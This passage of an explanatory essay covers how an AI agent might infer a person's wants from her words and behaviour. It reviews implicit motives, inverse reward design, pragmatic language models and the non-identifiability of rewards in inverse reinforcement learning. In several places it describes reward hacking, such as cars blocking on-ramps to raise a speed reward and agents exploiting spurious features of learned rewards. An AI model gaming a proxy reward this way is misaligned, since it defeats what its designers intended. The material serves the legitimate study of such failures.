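Supporters of the test answer that averages hide cases where it works. In *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes*, White Americans took one test about race and another about hair. Both predicted how far they supported a Black plaintiff who said a company had discriminated against her natural hairstyle, even after the researchers accounted for their openly stated views. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Data from Behavior Analysis on Anti-Black Bias* adds that small effects can still have meaningful consequences for a society. That is a fair reason to study a whole population, but a correlation of .079 is almost no help to an agent deciding what one woman wants tonight.

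The attitudes may not be unconscious either. In *Awareness and Calibration*, people predicted the pattern of their own scores for various baked goods, and their predictions correlated with the results at .55 on average. Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022), in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, found much the same with five tests of gender stereotypes. *Relationships between the race implicit association test and other measures* notes evidence that the race test and ordinary questionnaires measure the same underlying attitude.

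Implicit motives are closer to what people usually mean by an unconscious desire. *Are implicit motives revealed in mere words?* (Schultheiss, 2013) defines them as non-conscious preferences for certain classes of incentive. Researchers usually study the needs for power, achievement and affiliation. To measure these motives, psychologists ask people to write stories about ambiguous pictures, and trained coders look for signs of each motive in the stories. For example, a character who tries to make or keep a friend counts towards affiliation.

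Machines can already code stories for implicit motives. *Automatic implicit motive codings are at least as accurate as humans'* (2025) describes language models trained on stories coded by experts. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, the models scored between .88 and .92, while single human coders in earlier studies averaged .75 to .82. *Who We Are, Where We Are* (2026) has since applied these models to people's online posts.

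A machine can find what an expert would find in a text, but the expert may be wrong about the person. *Social Media Unrest Prediction during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) reports that implicit motives generally don't match the motives people say they have. Critics take this as a sign that the measure of implicit motives is unreliable, whereas supporters expect a mismatch because people describe themselves in ways that others approve of. Settling the matter requires evidence from outside the test, such as Schultheiss's finding that motive scores based on word counts helped predict emotional wellbeing when combined with people's progress towards their goals.

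Even if the measure is sound, the house agent would learn little from it. *Motivational Computing* (2026), a report on a similar model, says that the model had trouble with idiom, metaphor and indirect language, which are common in messages between lovers. The motives are also very broad. A strong need for affiliation would fit a wish to have the former partner back and a wish for more calls from her sister equally well.

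### Stored, competing or constructed

The idea of a stored desire doesn't depend on Freud's censor. *The Addict in Us all* argues that dopamine both forms lasting desires and triggers them. If researchers raise a rat's dopamine while it eats a certain food, the rat acquires a lasting disposition to want that food, and seeing the food later turns this disposition into an active desire. On this view, a machine could look for things a person keeps pursuing as circumstances change. If the woman has a stored desire for her former partner's company, signs of it should appear outside her bedroom. She might keep Fridays free or take a longer way home past his street. The 27 nights show only one behaviour at one time of day, so they are weak evidence of such a desire.

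If several mental processes compete, a person may have no single desire for a machine to find. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, count both reflective, conscious processes and automatic, unconscious ones as preferences if they produce a sense of liking or disliking. By that definition, the woman can have opposing preferences at once. She may feel a pull towards the messages at ten, dislike reading them, intend to be asleep by eleven and wish the pull would go away. A machine could learn what triggers each process without learning which one should count as what she wants.

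Context would be its best clue. Robinson and Berridge mention that flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving on a long flight until it is nearly over and they can soon smoke. Suppose the woman was sleeping at her sister's on the three nights when she left the messages alone. That would suggest her own bedroom sets off the urge, although her sister's company could also have eased a real longing.

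The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found evidence in the early 1970s that people construct some preferences on the spot. They offered people pairs of bets such as these:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Risky bet | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

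Many people chose to play the safe bet but set a higher selling price on the risky one. They seem to focus on the odds when choosing and on the size of the prize when setting a price. A machine that learned from their choices would infer that they preferred the safe bet, while one that learned from their prices would infer that they preferred the risky one.

Schilbach's 2020 MIT economics lecture, *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences*, pairs Nisbett and Wilson's work with a 2003 paper on "coherent arbitrariness" by Dan Ariely and colleagues. Ariely's group asked business students whether they would buy various goods at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for their highest bid. Students with digits in the top fifth bid about $56 for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth about $16. The amounts varied with an arbitrary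 number, but both groups bid more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball.

Choosing can also change what a person prefers. In a classic experiment, people rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate them again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's tends to fall. Critics pointed out that this could happen without any change of preference. Someone who gives two posters 6 out of 10 may have liked one slightly better all along, in which case both the choice and the second rating reveal that existing preference. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled studies designed to exclude this explanation and concluded that choosing does change preferences.

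The psychologist Nick Chater takes the view that people construct their desires furthest. In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), he argues that the mind has no hidden depths and that people improvise their motives from moment to moment, using memories of earlier improvisations. If he is right, an agent could predict what the woman would say under given conditions, but there would be no prior answer for it to discover. She might sincerely say that she wants her former partner back when asked at eleven at night with the messages open, and sincerely say that she doesn't when asked at noon, so the agent would help to decide what she wants by choosing when to ask.

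Chater's view does not easily explain the cocaine experiment. If people improvised their wants from their beliefs, they would have had no reason to favour one of two buttons that both seemed worthless. Something in them had kept track of the drug without their knowledge. For wants built up by repeated reward, such as those for drugs, food or checking a phone, the evidence favours competing processes, some of which rest on lasting dispositions that a cue can trigger. The idea that people construct their wants on the spot fits better when they have little experience or have to put a figure on something, such as the value of a calm evening. There is least support for Freud's idea that the mind stores detailed wishes whole and keeps them in disguise.

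The woman's supposed wish to have her former partner back has elements of each kind. An old attachment could well produce a pull that she doesn't recognise, and an agent might detect it and work out what triggers it. But wanting him back also means preferring a life with him to the life she has now, and she may never have compared the two. If she hasn't, she has not yet made up her mind, so her logs cannot show which life she prefers.

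## How can a system infer an aim from a faulty statement of it?

The only thing the woman has told the agent herself is that she wants calmer evenings. Her wish leaves a lot out, but the agent can work out which aims would have led her to choose those words over others. Inverse reward design (IRD) similarly infers the reward function someone intended from the proxy reward they wrote and the situations they wrote it for. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed it for engineers who program robots, and later researchers applied the same reasoning to speech.

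### A reward function as evidence

The engineer whose robot drove into lava had set no penalty for it, so a robot that takes her reward function literally treats lava as harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a robot should instead treat the function as evidence about what she wants. She had tested the function on a map with dirt and grass but no lava, and it produced good driving there. A function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same driving on that map, so her tests gave no evidence about how she wants the robot to treat lava.

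If two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind, her choice of reward function isn't evidence for one over the other, even if she wrote one of them. If those situations included grass but not lava, a robot that reasons this way should be fairly sure how she values grass and unsure how she values lava.

IRD needs a world model, which describes where the robot can go and what its actions do but contains no rewards. The designer has a true reward in mind and picks a proxy from those she could write, expecting the robot to act on it in that world. Given a set of candidate true rewards, IRD estimates how likely each is to be the one she had in mind, based on the world model, the proxy she chose, the others she could have written, and a prediction of how the robot would act on each proxy.

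### The formula

IRD assumes that designers are good at writing rewards, but not perfect. The better the behaviour that a proxy produces in training, judged by the designer's true aim, the more likely she is to write it:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w* · φ(ξ)])

The left side is the probability that she writes the proxy w̃ if her true aim is w* and she has the world M̃ in mind. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

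| Symbol | Meaning | In the engineer's case |
|---|---|---|
| w* | The true weights, or how many points each feature is worth to her | Grass is bad and lava is terrible |
| w̃ | The weights she wrote down | Grass is bad, with no penalty for lava |
| M̃ | The world model she had in mind | A map of dirt and grass |
| ξ | One complete route | Round the lawn to the target |
| φ(ξ) | The features of that route, as numbers | Six steps, none on grass |
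| E | The average over the routes the robot would take in M̃ if it acted on w̃ | Mostly routes that avoid the lawn |
| β | How good she is at writing rewards | High if she is careful |

The route's true value, w* · φ(ξ), is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its true weight. If β is 1, one extra point of true value makes a proxy about 2.7 times as likely. If β is 0, she writes proxies at random, so the robot can learn nothing from them.

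By Bayes' rule, the probability of an aim given the proxy is proportional to the probability of the proxy given that aim, times how plausible the aim was to begin with. To calculate the probability of the proxy given an aim, the robot has to divide the exponential by a normalising term, which is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy she could have written.

A small example shows why this term matters. Suppose each step costs one point and the training map offers two routes to the target. One takes six steps on dirt. The other takes four steps, two of them on grass. The engineer can write "grass costs 3 extra", which sends the robot along the dirt, or "grass costs nothing extra", which sends it over the lawn. The true values of the routes depend on what she really wants:

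| Route | If she minds grass (3 points a square) | If she doesn't mind grass |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt, six steps | −6 | −6 |
| Lawn, four steps | −10 | −4 |

The engineer writes "grass costs 3 extra", and the robot takes the dirt route. That route is worth −6 under both aims, so the exponential alone doesn't distinguish them. The robot can distinguish them by considering the other proxy she could have written, which leads to a route worth −10 if she minds grass and −4 if she doesn't. With β at 1, an engineer who minds grass writes the first proxy with probability e^−6 / (e^−6 + e^−10), or about 98%. One who doesn't mind it writes that proxy with probability e^−6 / (e^−6 + e^−4), or about 12%. If both aims were equally plausible at first, the robot can now be 89% sure that she minds grass.

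The sum is easy to compute for two proxies. But if the weights can take any value, there are infinitely many proxies, and the robot has to plan a route for each one before it can score it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore approximate the sum. One of their methods scores a random sample of proxies. Another treats the proxy's behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer her aim from those demonstrations. The better she is assumed to be at writing rewards, the larger β is.

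### Crossing the lava

Now suppose she might also want the penalty for lava to be either 0 or 10, and that the two are equally likely before she writes her proxy. No training route touches lava, so both possibilities fit the proxy equally well and the odds stay even.

The robot then finds that a shortcut over lava would save 3 points. A literal robot calculates a gain of 3 and crosses. A robot that uses IRD allows a 50% chance that lava carries a 10-point penalty, so it calculates an expected value of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (3 − 10) = −2 and goes around. It would cross only if it put the chance of the penalty below 30%.

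Maximising the average won't always keep the robot off the lava. If lava were equally likely to lose the robot 10 points or earn it 10, the shortcut would still have an average value of +3, and the robot would cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this amounts to acting on a single averaged reward function, which ignores the uncertainty the robot has just worked out. Their robot instead draws a sample of likely aims and picks the route that does best under the worst of them. Here, the shortcut is worth −7 under the worst aim, so the robot goes round.

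Planning for the worst case also requires a reference point, because a reward is only good or bad compared with something. If the starting position counts as zero under every possible aim, a robot that is very uncertain about its aim tends to stay where it is. In a preliminary comparison, the robot did best when its average behaviour in training counted as zero, which makes it fall back on something like that behaviour. The researchers expected the best reference point to vary with the situation.

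### Tests of the idea

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in Lavaland, a grid on which a simulated robot moves towards a target. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were also 5% lava. The researchers counted how often the robot went onto lava in four conditions:

| Condition | What the robot could detect | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Each terrain, including lava | The proxy put no meaningful weight on lava |
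| Reward hacking | Readings from two sensors that always agreed in training | Lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per square, with no label for lava | The designer fitted the proxy to examples of the safe terrains only |
| Classifier | The output of a program that labelled every square dirt, grass or target | The program could label lava as the target |

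Robots that combined IRD with worst-case planning went onto lava less often than the literal robot, even when they used raw observations and had no prior information about lava. In the reward hacking condition, they headed for squares that both sensors identified as the target. Every method did much worse with the classifier, because its labels omitted the differences that could have made the robot cautious.

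The experiment shows that the calculation works if designers make the kind of mistake it assumes, but it didn't test whether people do, because the researchers supplied the proxies themselves and, in two conditions, picked them at random.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) tests a method in which people write a separate reward function for each training environment. Designers usually look for one function that works in every environment, and a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. The method uses inverse reward design (IRD) to combine the separate functions, treating each as a separate piece of evidence about the same aim. Thirty people tried it on grid worlds, and 60 tried it on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Compared with writing a single function, it took 51.4% less time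 on average and led to 69.8% less regret, which is the value lost by not acting on the true reward.

Separate functions helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. When every environment contained all five, people had to think about everything at once even with separate functions, and the two methods did about equally well. Participants also had an easier job than most designers, because the researchers showed them the route the robot should take, so they had to express an aim but not decide on one.

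*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) deals with things the designer knows about but never had to specify. In the paper's example, Alice sets up a program that buys her flights. She would pay $5 extra to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. When the program picks a $6 flight with a layover, she adds a penalty for layovers. It then picks the $7 nonstop flight she wants, so she stops adjusting it. The program never chose an overnight flight by mistake in her tests, so she forgot to penalise overnight flights, and next time it buys one.

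Plain IRD can't settle this, because it learns from her final reward function only that the $7 flight was best. The active version asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would buy an expensive daytime flight and one that would buy a cheaper overnight flight. Neither flight is her ideal, but her choice shows how she feels about flying overnight. In simulations, small questions like this led to better decisions than plain IRD after as few as five answers. The simulated users answered according to the same formula the program used to interpret their answers, so real users would probably be harder to learn from.

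Mindermann and colleagues note that their method, which asks questions about the training environment, can't learn the weight of something absent from that environment either, as lava was.

### From rewards to words

Listeners make similar inferences in conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in the 1970s that people interpret a remark partly by considering what else the speaker could have said. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe IRD as a version of this process, called pragmatic interpretation, in which the designer is the speaker and the reward function is the remark.

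*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) uses an example to explain the Rational Speech Acts framework, the usual mathematical model of how listeners infer a speaker's meaning. Alice tells Bob, "I ate some of the cookies", which is literally true even if she ate all of them. But if she had, "all" would have been more precise, so Bob concludes that she didn't eat them all.

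Suppose there were three cookies and Alice is equally likely to have eaten one, two or three. A literal listener who hears "some" gives each number a probability of 1/3. In the model, Alice tends to choose the word that gives this listener the most accurate picture. If she ate all three, "all" would give the right answer a probability of 1, and "some" would give it 1/3. With β at 1, she picks words in proportion to these probabilities, so she says "some" only a quarter of the time. If she ate one or two, she always says "some", because "all" would be false. Bob reasons backwards from her word and calculates 0.25 / (1 + 1 + 0.25), so the chance that she ate all three falls from 33% to 11%.

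Sumers and colleagues modeled a speaker who chooses words to lead the listener to act well, rather than to give the listener accurate beliefs. In this model, an utterance works like a proxy reward. To test it, they had 99 people play mushroom guides who advised tourists. The guides could give an instruction, such as which mushroom to pick, or a description, such as how good or bad spotted mushrooms are. They mostly gave instructions to tourists who would visit only the patch in view, and descriptions to those who would go on to patches nobody had seen.

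A listener has to know how many situations a speaker was thinking about. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), also by Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, simulated speakers who considered only the patch in front of them. A pragmatic listener that assumed they were also thinking of later patches inferred too much from their words and chose worse than a literal listener. A listener that inferred how many situations the speaker had in mind, along with the aim, largely avoided the problem. With the 2,772 pieces of advice from the human guides, this kind of listener earned about a fifth more on future patches than a literal one. Listeners that assumed a fixed range of situations also did better than the literal one, but by less.

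A person's choice of words can also show which part of a situation matters to them. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) consider a customer who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" when that flight is expensive. Judging by the flight alone, a booking program might conclude that she likes JetBlue and high prices. But she didn't ask for "the expensive flight", so she probably cares about the airline and may still prefer to pay less. Lin and colleagues collected 2,568 such requests from pairs of people playing a booking game. A model that used the wording as well as the chosen flight was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that used language only to identify the flight.

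### What "calmer" tells the agent

The woman said "calmer", although "quieter" would have been more precise if she cared only about noise. A pragmatic agent should therefore doubt that less noise is all she wants, much as Bob doubts that Alice ate every cookie. She also said "evenings" and didn't tell the agent to switch anything off, which suggests she was thinking beyond tonight.

Next, the agent needs to consider which evenings she had in mind. Suppose her sister was travelling and hadn't called all week, and the woman was annoyed by work messages and a loud dishwasher. As with the lava, nothing in the situations she was thinking of depended on the calls, so her wish fits those evenings equally well whether she treasures her sister's calls or wouldn't miss them.

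Blocking a call gains 15 points on the noise score described earlier. That leaves a net gain of 15 if the call is worth nothing to her, but a net loss of 45 if it is worth 60 points. If the two cases are equally likely, the average effect of blocking is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × (−45) = −15 points, so the agent should let her sister through.

A sensible agent would start with better than even odds that she wants the calls, because most people want to hear from a sister who calls every night. IRD stops the agent from treating her silence about the calls as permission to block them. What the agent concludes she probably wants then depends on the prior odds, which IRD does not supply.

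The agent also goes wrong if it overestimates how much she had considered. If it assumes she had thought about every kind of evening, including those when her sister calls, it may conclude that she left out an exception on purpose and block the call.

A possible remedy, based on the method of Ratner and colleagues, is for her to describe what she wants on a work night, on a night when her sister calls and on a night with guests. The agent could then look for one aim that fits all three wishes. Each wish would be easier to state than a rule for every evening, but she would still have to think of the kinds of evening that matter.

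### Where the inference fails

The robot in Lavaland had an exact model of the training world, but an agent in a home can only guess which evenings a person was picturing when she spoke. It has to rely on the date, the conversation and recent events in the house. If it guesses wrong, it may treat something she overlooked as an instruction.

The true aim also has to be among the candidates. Mindermann and colleagues tested this by giving simulated users aims in which the value of one feature depended on another. When the program considered only aims without this dependence, it became confident but still chose badly. A house agent would have the same problem if it considered only aims about noise, light and interruptions when the woman's idea of calm was having company. As it gathered more evidence, it would become more confident in whichever wrong aim fit best.

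Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot that plans for the worst case will avoid anything unfamiliar, including a giant pot of gold as well as lava. An agent this cautious might never suggest that she join a choir on Thursdays, because she wasn't thinking of an evening like that when she made the wish. Follow-up questions could help, and the researchers expected such questions to be the key to using IRD well.

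The assumption that a proxy works well in training can also fail. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, point out that it doesn't hold in the benchmarks they study. For example, a designer who wants traffic to flow might reward a high average speed, and cars could then raise the average by blocking the on-ramps to a highway. This behaviour is bad even in the situation she had in mind, but IRD would treat it as roughly what she wanted, because it assumes she would otherwise have written a different reward.

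Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead keep the proxy and learn a correction to it. They compare the behaviour of an agent that maximises the proxy with that of a safer existing system, and ask people which is better. When the proxy ranks the two wrongly, their method mainly lowers the score of the behaviour people disliked and leaves the rest of the proxy unchanged. In tests with simulated preferences, this took far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. In the woman's case, the system would keep "calmer" as its starting point and change its behaviour after she complained about a particular evening.

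IRD also assumes that a designer's mistakes are random and independent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic mistakes to future work. This gap is serious for unconscious motives, because someone who doesn't know she wants something will leave it out of her instructions every time.

### Versions for language models

Recent work still treats a stated aim as only evidence of the intended one, but often uses a different calculation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a system against the set of all proxy rewards that correlate closely enough with the true reward, without first inferring which aim the designer had in mind.

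*GIFT* (2026) uses a language model for much of the inference. The model describes the intent behind a user's demonstrations, works out which similarities matter for that intent, and matches each new situation to the most similar one from training. An agent that had learned to hold work messages could then treat a late request from a tennis club as the same sort of interruption, whereas plain IRD would only have flagged the tennis club as unfamiliar. But the method relies on the model to pick the right similarity. If the model grouped messages by their arrival in the evening, the agent could hold the sister's call too.

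Other researchers train the models to interpret language better. *PragReST* (2026) teaches them to compare what a speaker said with what the speaker would probably have said if they had meant something else, as Bob did with the cookies. Speakers can cancel such an inference, as when Alice adds, "in fact, I ate them all." *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) studies whether models can drop one that turns out to be wrong. A house agent needs that ability in case the woman says that this week she doesn't want to talk to her sister either.

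Inferring the aim still seems to be the weak point. In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2026), the strongest models made almost no errors in some planning tasks when given a person's preference, but did much worse when they had to infer it from a few demonstrations and a vague instruction. Models could apply a preference in unfamiliar rooms if they had put it into words, but not if they had only imitated the demonstrations. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) finds that models represent an unstated intent more reliably than they act on it.

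### Forgotten and denied

The woman mentioned neither the sister's call nor the supposed wish to have the former partner back. She forgot the call, but she might deny the wish even if the agent asked about it.

IRD is poorly suited to the second case because it assumes that people choose words that serve their aims. Suppose the agent considers just two things she might say, "make my evenings calmer" and "help me get him back", and each scores 3 points if it matches her aim and 0 if it doesn't. With β at 1, a woman who wanted him back would ask for calmer evenings only about 5% of the time, while one who wanted calm would do so about 95% of the time. If the agent began at even odds, then after she asked for calmer evenings it would put the chance that she wants him back at about 5%.

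That is a reasonable conclusion about a desire she knows of and is willing to mention. But an unconscious desire doesn't guide her choice of words in this way, and she might ask for calmer evenings whether she has it or not. The agent should then keep its initial estimate, whether that was even odds or something else. If the desire is making her evenings restless, the wish would be slight evidence for it, but grief or household noise might also be the cause.

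An agent that learns only from her wish therefore has no good reason to book the restaurant table. If a desire doesn't affect what she asks for, any evidence of it has to come from what she does.

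## Can behaviour show what someone wants underneath?

Economists and computer scientists have formulas that estimate what someone wants from a record of their behaviour, such as the woman's 27 nights of reading. The formulas work well for people who reliably choose what they prefer. But if the woman may be acting against her own wishes, the same record can support opposite conclusions, and logging more nights won't show which is right.

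### From actions to rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a system to collect as much reward as it can from a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell suggested two uses for IRL: learning a skill from someone who has it, and finding out what a natural system, such as an animal, is trying to achieve.

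An action can be worth taking for what it leads to, so IRL works with an action's total value, written Q:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[V(s′)]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in situation s, and E[V(s′)] is the average value of the situation that follows. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a person gives to the next step compared with this one. If she always takes the best action a*, then

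Q(s, a*) ≥ Q(s, a) for every available action a

and IRL looks for reward functions that make this true of everything she did.

Suppose reading the messages gives the woman 3 points of comfort tonight and loses her 4 points through tiredness tomorrow, while leaving them alone is worth 0. If γ is 0.5, reading is worth 3 − 2 = 1, so she should read. If γ is 0.9, it is worth 3 − 3.6 = −0.6, so she shouldn't. An agent that sees her reading can infer something about how these numbers combine, but not the value of each one.

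There are usually many reward functions under which the observed behaviour is optimal. One that gives every outcome 0 always qualifies, because no action is then better than any other. Ng and Russell dealt with this by preferring reward functions under which the observed behaviour scores clearly higher than the alternatives.

Rawat and Rust (2026) say in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the largest published use of IRL is probably in Google Maps. Researchers used 110 million trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Route choice suits the method because few drivers repeatedly take a road they wish they could avoid.

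In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that a system can do nearly as well as an expert, by the expert's own standard, without recovering the expert's reward function. That may be enough for a robot learning to drive. But a house agent that matched the woman's behaviour would open the messages for her about 27 nights in 30, which wouldn't help her if she wishes she didn't read them.

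### Twenty-seven nights in thirty

People don't always take their best option, so most later methods assume that they are "noisily rational", meaning that they choose better options more often:

P(a) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / (the sum of exp(β × Q(s, a′)) over every available action a′)

IRD uses the same kind of formula for a designer's choice of reward, and β again measures how reliable the designer is. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) called a closely related model the most popular form of IRL.

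With only two options, the formula simplifies to

ln(P(read) / P(leave)) = β × (Q(read) − Q(leave))

The woman read the messages on 27 of 30 nights, so the agent can estimate P(read) at about 0.9. That gives odds of 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. If the model is right, β times the difference in value is about 2.2. Thirty nights is a small sample, though, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 3.5.

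The agent doesn't know β. If β is 1, reading the messages is worth 2.2 points more to her than leaving them alone, and if β is 0.1, it is worth 22 points more. A steady person with a slight preference and an erratic person with a strong one would produce the same log.

The log can also show only the difference in value between reading the messages and leaving them alone. With β at 1, that difference is 2.2, so reading is worth 2.2 if leaving them alone is worth 0. But if leaving them alone means lying awake and miserable, at −5, then reading is worth −2.8 and she is choosing the less bad option. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general limit, which is that behaviour alone determines a reward function only up to a term that depends on the person's situation. In this example, that term is how good or bad her evenings are whatever she does.

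Economists often get round the problem by fixing the value of one option in advance. Rawat and Rust mention a study of people who read fiction in instalments, in which the researchers set the value of quitting at 0. Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is wrong, the model can fit the behaviour perfectly and still get the rewards wrong.

### Comparing evenings

Instead of only watching, an agent can show someone two outcomes and ask which she prefers. The usual formula for learning from such pairwise comparisons is

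P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the two-option formula again, with β absorbed into the scale of the scores. Statisticians call it the Bradley–Terry model. A system learns by adjusting its scores until the formula gives the highest possible probability to the choices people made.

Suppose the agent describes pairs of evenings to the woman, and three times out of four she chooses the one with her phone in another room over the one with it by the bed. The scores of the two options then differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. Unlike the logs, comparisons like this can cover evenings she has never had.

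But the scores also reflect whatever else influences her answers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a learned reward as a mixture of what people would really find acceptable and a spurious feature that happened to earn rewards in the data. Suppose 70% of an evening's score reflects how good it would be for her and 30% how wholesome its description sounds. Making the evening 2 points better adds 1.4 to the score, while making the description 10 points more wholesome adds 3, so an agent that maximises the score will make the description sound more wholesome.

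Her answers may also conflict with what she does at night. The comparisons suggest she would rather have the phone out of reach, while the logs suggest she would rather read. Either her answers or her behaviour may be a mistake by her own standards, but neither formula shows which.

### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how deep this problem goes. They split a person into two parts. The reward function R gives the value of each action in each situation. The planner p, which includes all her habits and biases, turns that reward into a policy π, a rule for what she does in every situation. An agent can observe only the policy, and has to find a planner and a reward that together produce it:

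p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the agent knows a person's policy perfectly, including what she would do in situations that have never come up. The agent still can't infer her reward function, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof uses a planner that outputs her policy whatever reward it receives. With this planner, every reward function produces the same policy, so the agent can't use the policy to rule any of them out.

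Three of the pairs that fit are especially simple, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate:

| Pair | Planner | Reward | What it implies about the woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Indifferent: outputs her behaviour whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| (p_g, R_π) | Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does exactly what she wants |
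| (−p_g, −R_π) | Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she least wants |

Sensible explanations have a similar problem. Take any plausible account of the woman's planner and reward, and reverse the sign of every reward. Then replace the planner with one that reverses the sign of any reward before using it. The two reversals cancel out:

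(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

If her behaviour is consistent with the theory that she wants sleep and company but is bad at getting them, it is equally consistent with the theory that she wants to be sleepless and lonely but is bad at achieving it.

Acting on the wrong theory can be costly. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, who proved that whatever policy an agent follows, some reward function would make its regret (the value it loses) at least half of the largest regret possible:

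max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × (max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R))

Suppose the agent must either show the woman the messages or hide them, and each option is worth somewhere between −1 and 1 to her. If it chooses an option worth −1 when the other was worth 1, its regret is the difference, 2, which is the largest possible. An agent that always shows the messages, or always hides them, risks a regret of 2. If it tosses a coin, its average regret is at most 1, and no other strategy can guarantee less.

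### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists often prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them.

Running a planner on its reward produces the policy, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The three degenerate pairs add only a few lines to that shortest program, such as an instruction to give 1 point for whatever the policy does, so they are all close to the simplest pair possible.

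A sensible account must specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, it must explain why an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. It also depends on judgements about what counts as a mistake, which a full description of the behaviour doesn't contain. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the sensible account is probably longer than the degenerate ones, but they offer this as a conjecture because nobody has a formal definition of a sensible account.

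Suppose the shortest program for the woman's policy takes 1,000 bits, a degenerate pair takes 1,010 and the sensible account takes 1,300. A standard simplicity rule halves a theory's odds for each extra bit, so it would favour the degenerate pair over the sensible account by 2^290 to 1. Reversing the sensible account only adds two minus signs, so the reversed version might take 1,305 bits, and the rule would barely distinguish what she wants from its opposite.

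Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't penalise the indifferent planner, because it takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Requiring a simple reward function doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, since it is paired with a reward that is always 0, and requiring a simple planner doesn't exclude the greedy one. The result does depend on the programming language, and someone could invent a language that writes the sensible account as a single symbol, but only if they already knew what that account was.

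### Three accounts of the same nights

The calculation for the woman's 27 nights assumed that she is noisily rational. Other planners fit the log just as well:

| Planner | How it chooses | Value of reading minus leaving, if β is 1 | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | Favours options she values more | +2.2 | She wants to read the messages |
| Reversed | Favours options she values less | −2.2 | She is averse to reading them |
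| Habit | Reads 90% of the time whatever she values | Could be anything | Nothing about what she wants |

Her particular sequence of nights has the same probability under all three accounts, 0.9^27 × 0.1^3, so by Bayes' rule the log doesn't change their relative odds. All three also imply a 90% chance that she will read tomorrow, so another month of the same logs wouldn't help tell them apart.

The noisily rational planner supports the theory that "she secretly wants him back", although wanting to read someone's messages is not the same as wanting the person. The reversed planner supports "she wants to forget and cannot stop". A planner that works backwards only at ten at night, with the phone in her hand, is close to what people mean by a compulsion, and Robinson and Berridge's work on wanting without liking makes this explanation hard to dismiss. If the planner worked backwards all the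 time, it would imply that she hates eating, sleeping and talking to her sister, which hardly anyone would believe.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example, in which Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds two particular cards, and she calls his bet. She may want the money, and have worked out that he is unlikely to hold those cards. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and have inferred from his confidence that he does hold them. Her call fits both explanations, even though in one she is trying to win the hand and in the other she is trying to lose it.

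If Alice were a computer program, someone could read her code and see whether it calculates the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. That works only if the labels in the code mean what they seem to mean. The equivalent for a person would be finding the right "symbols" in her brain.

### Building known biases into the model

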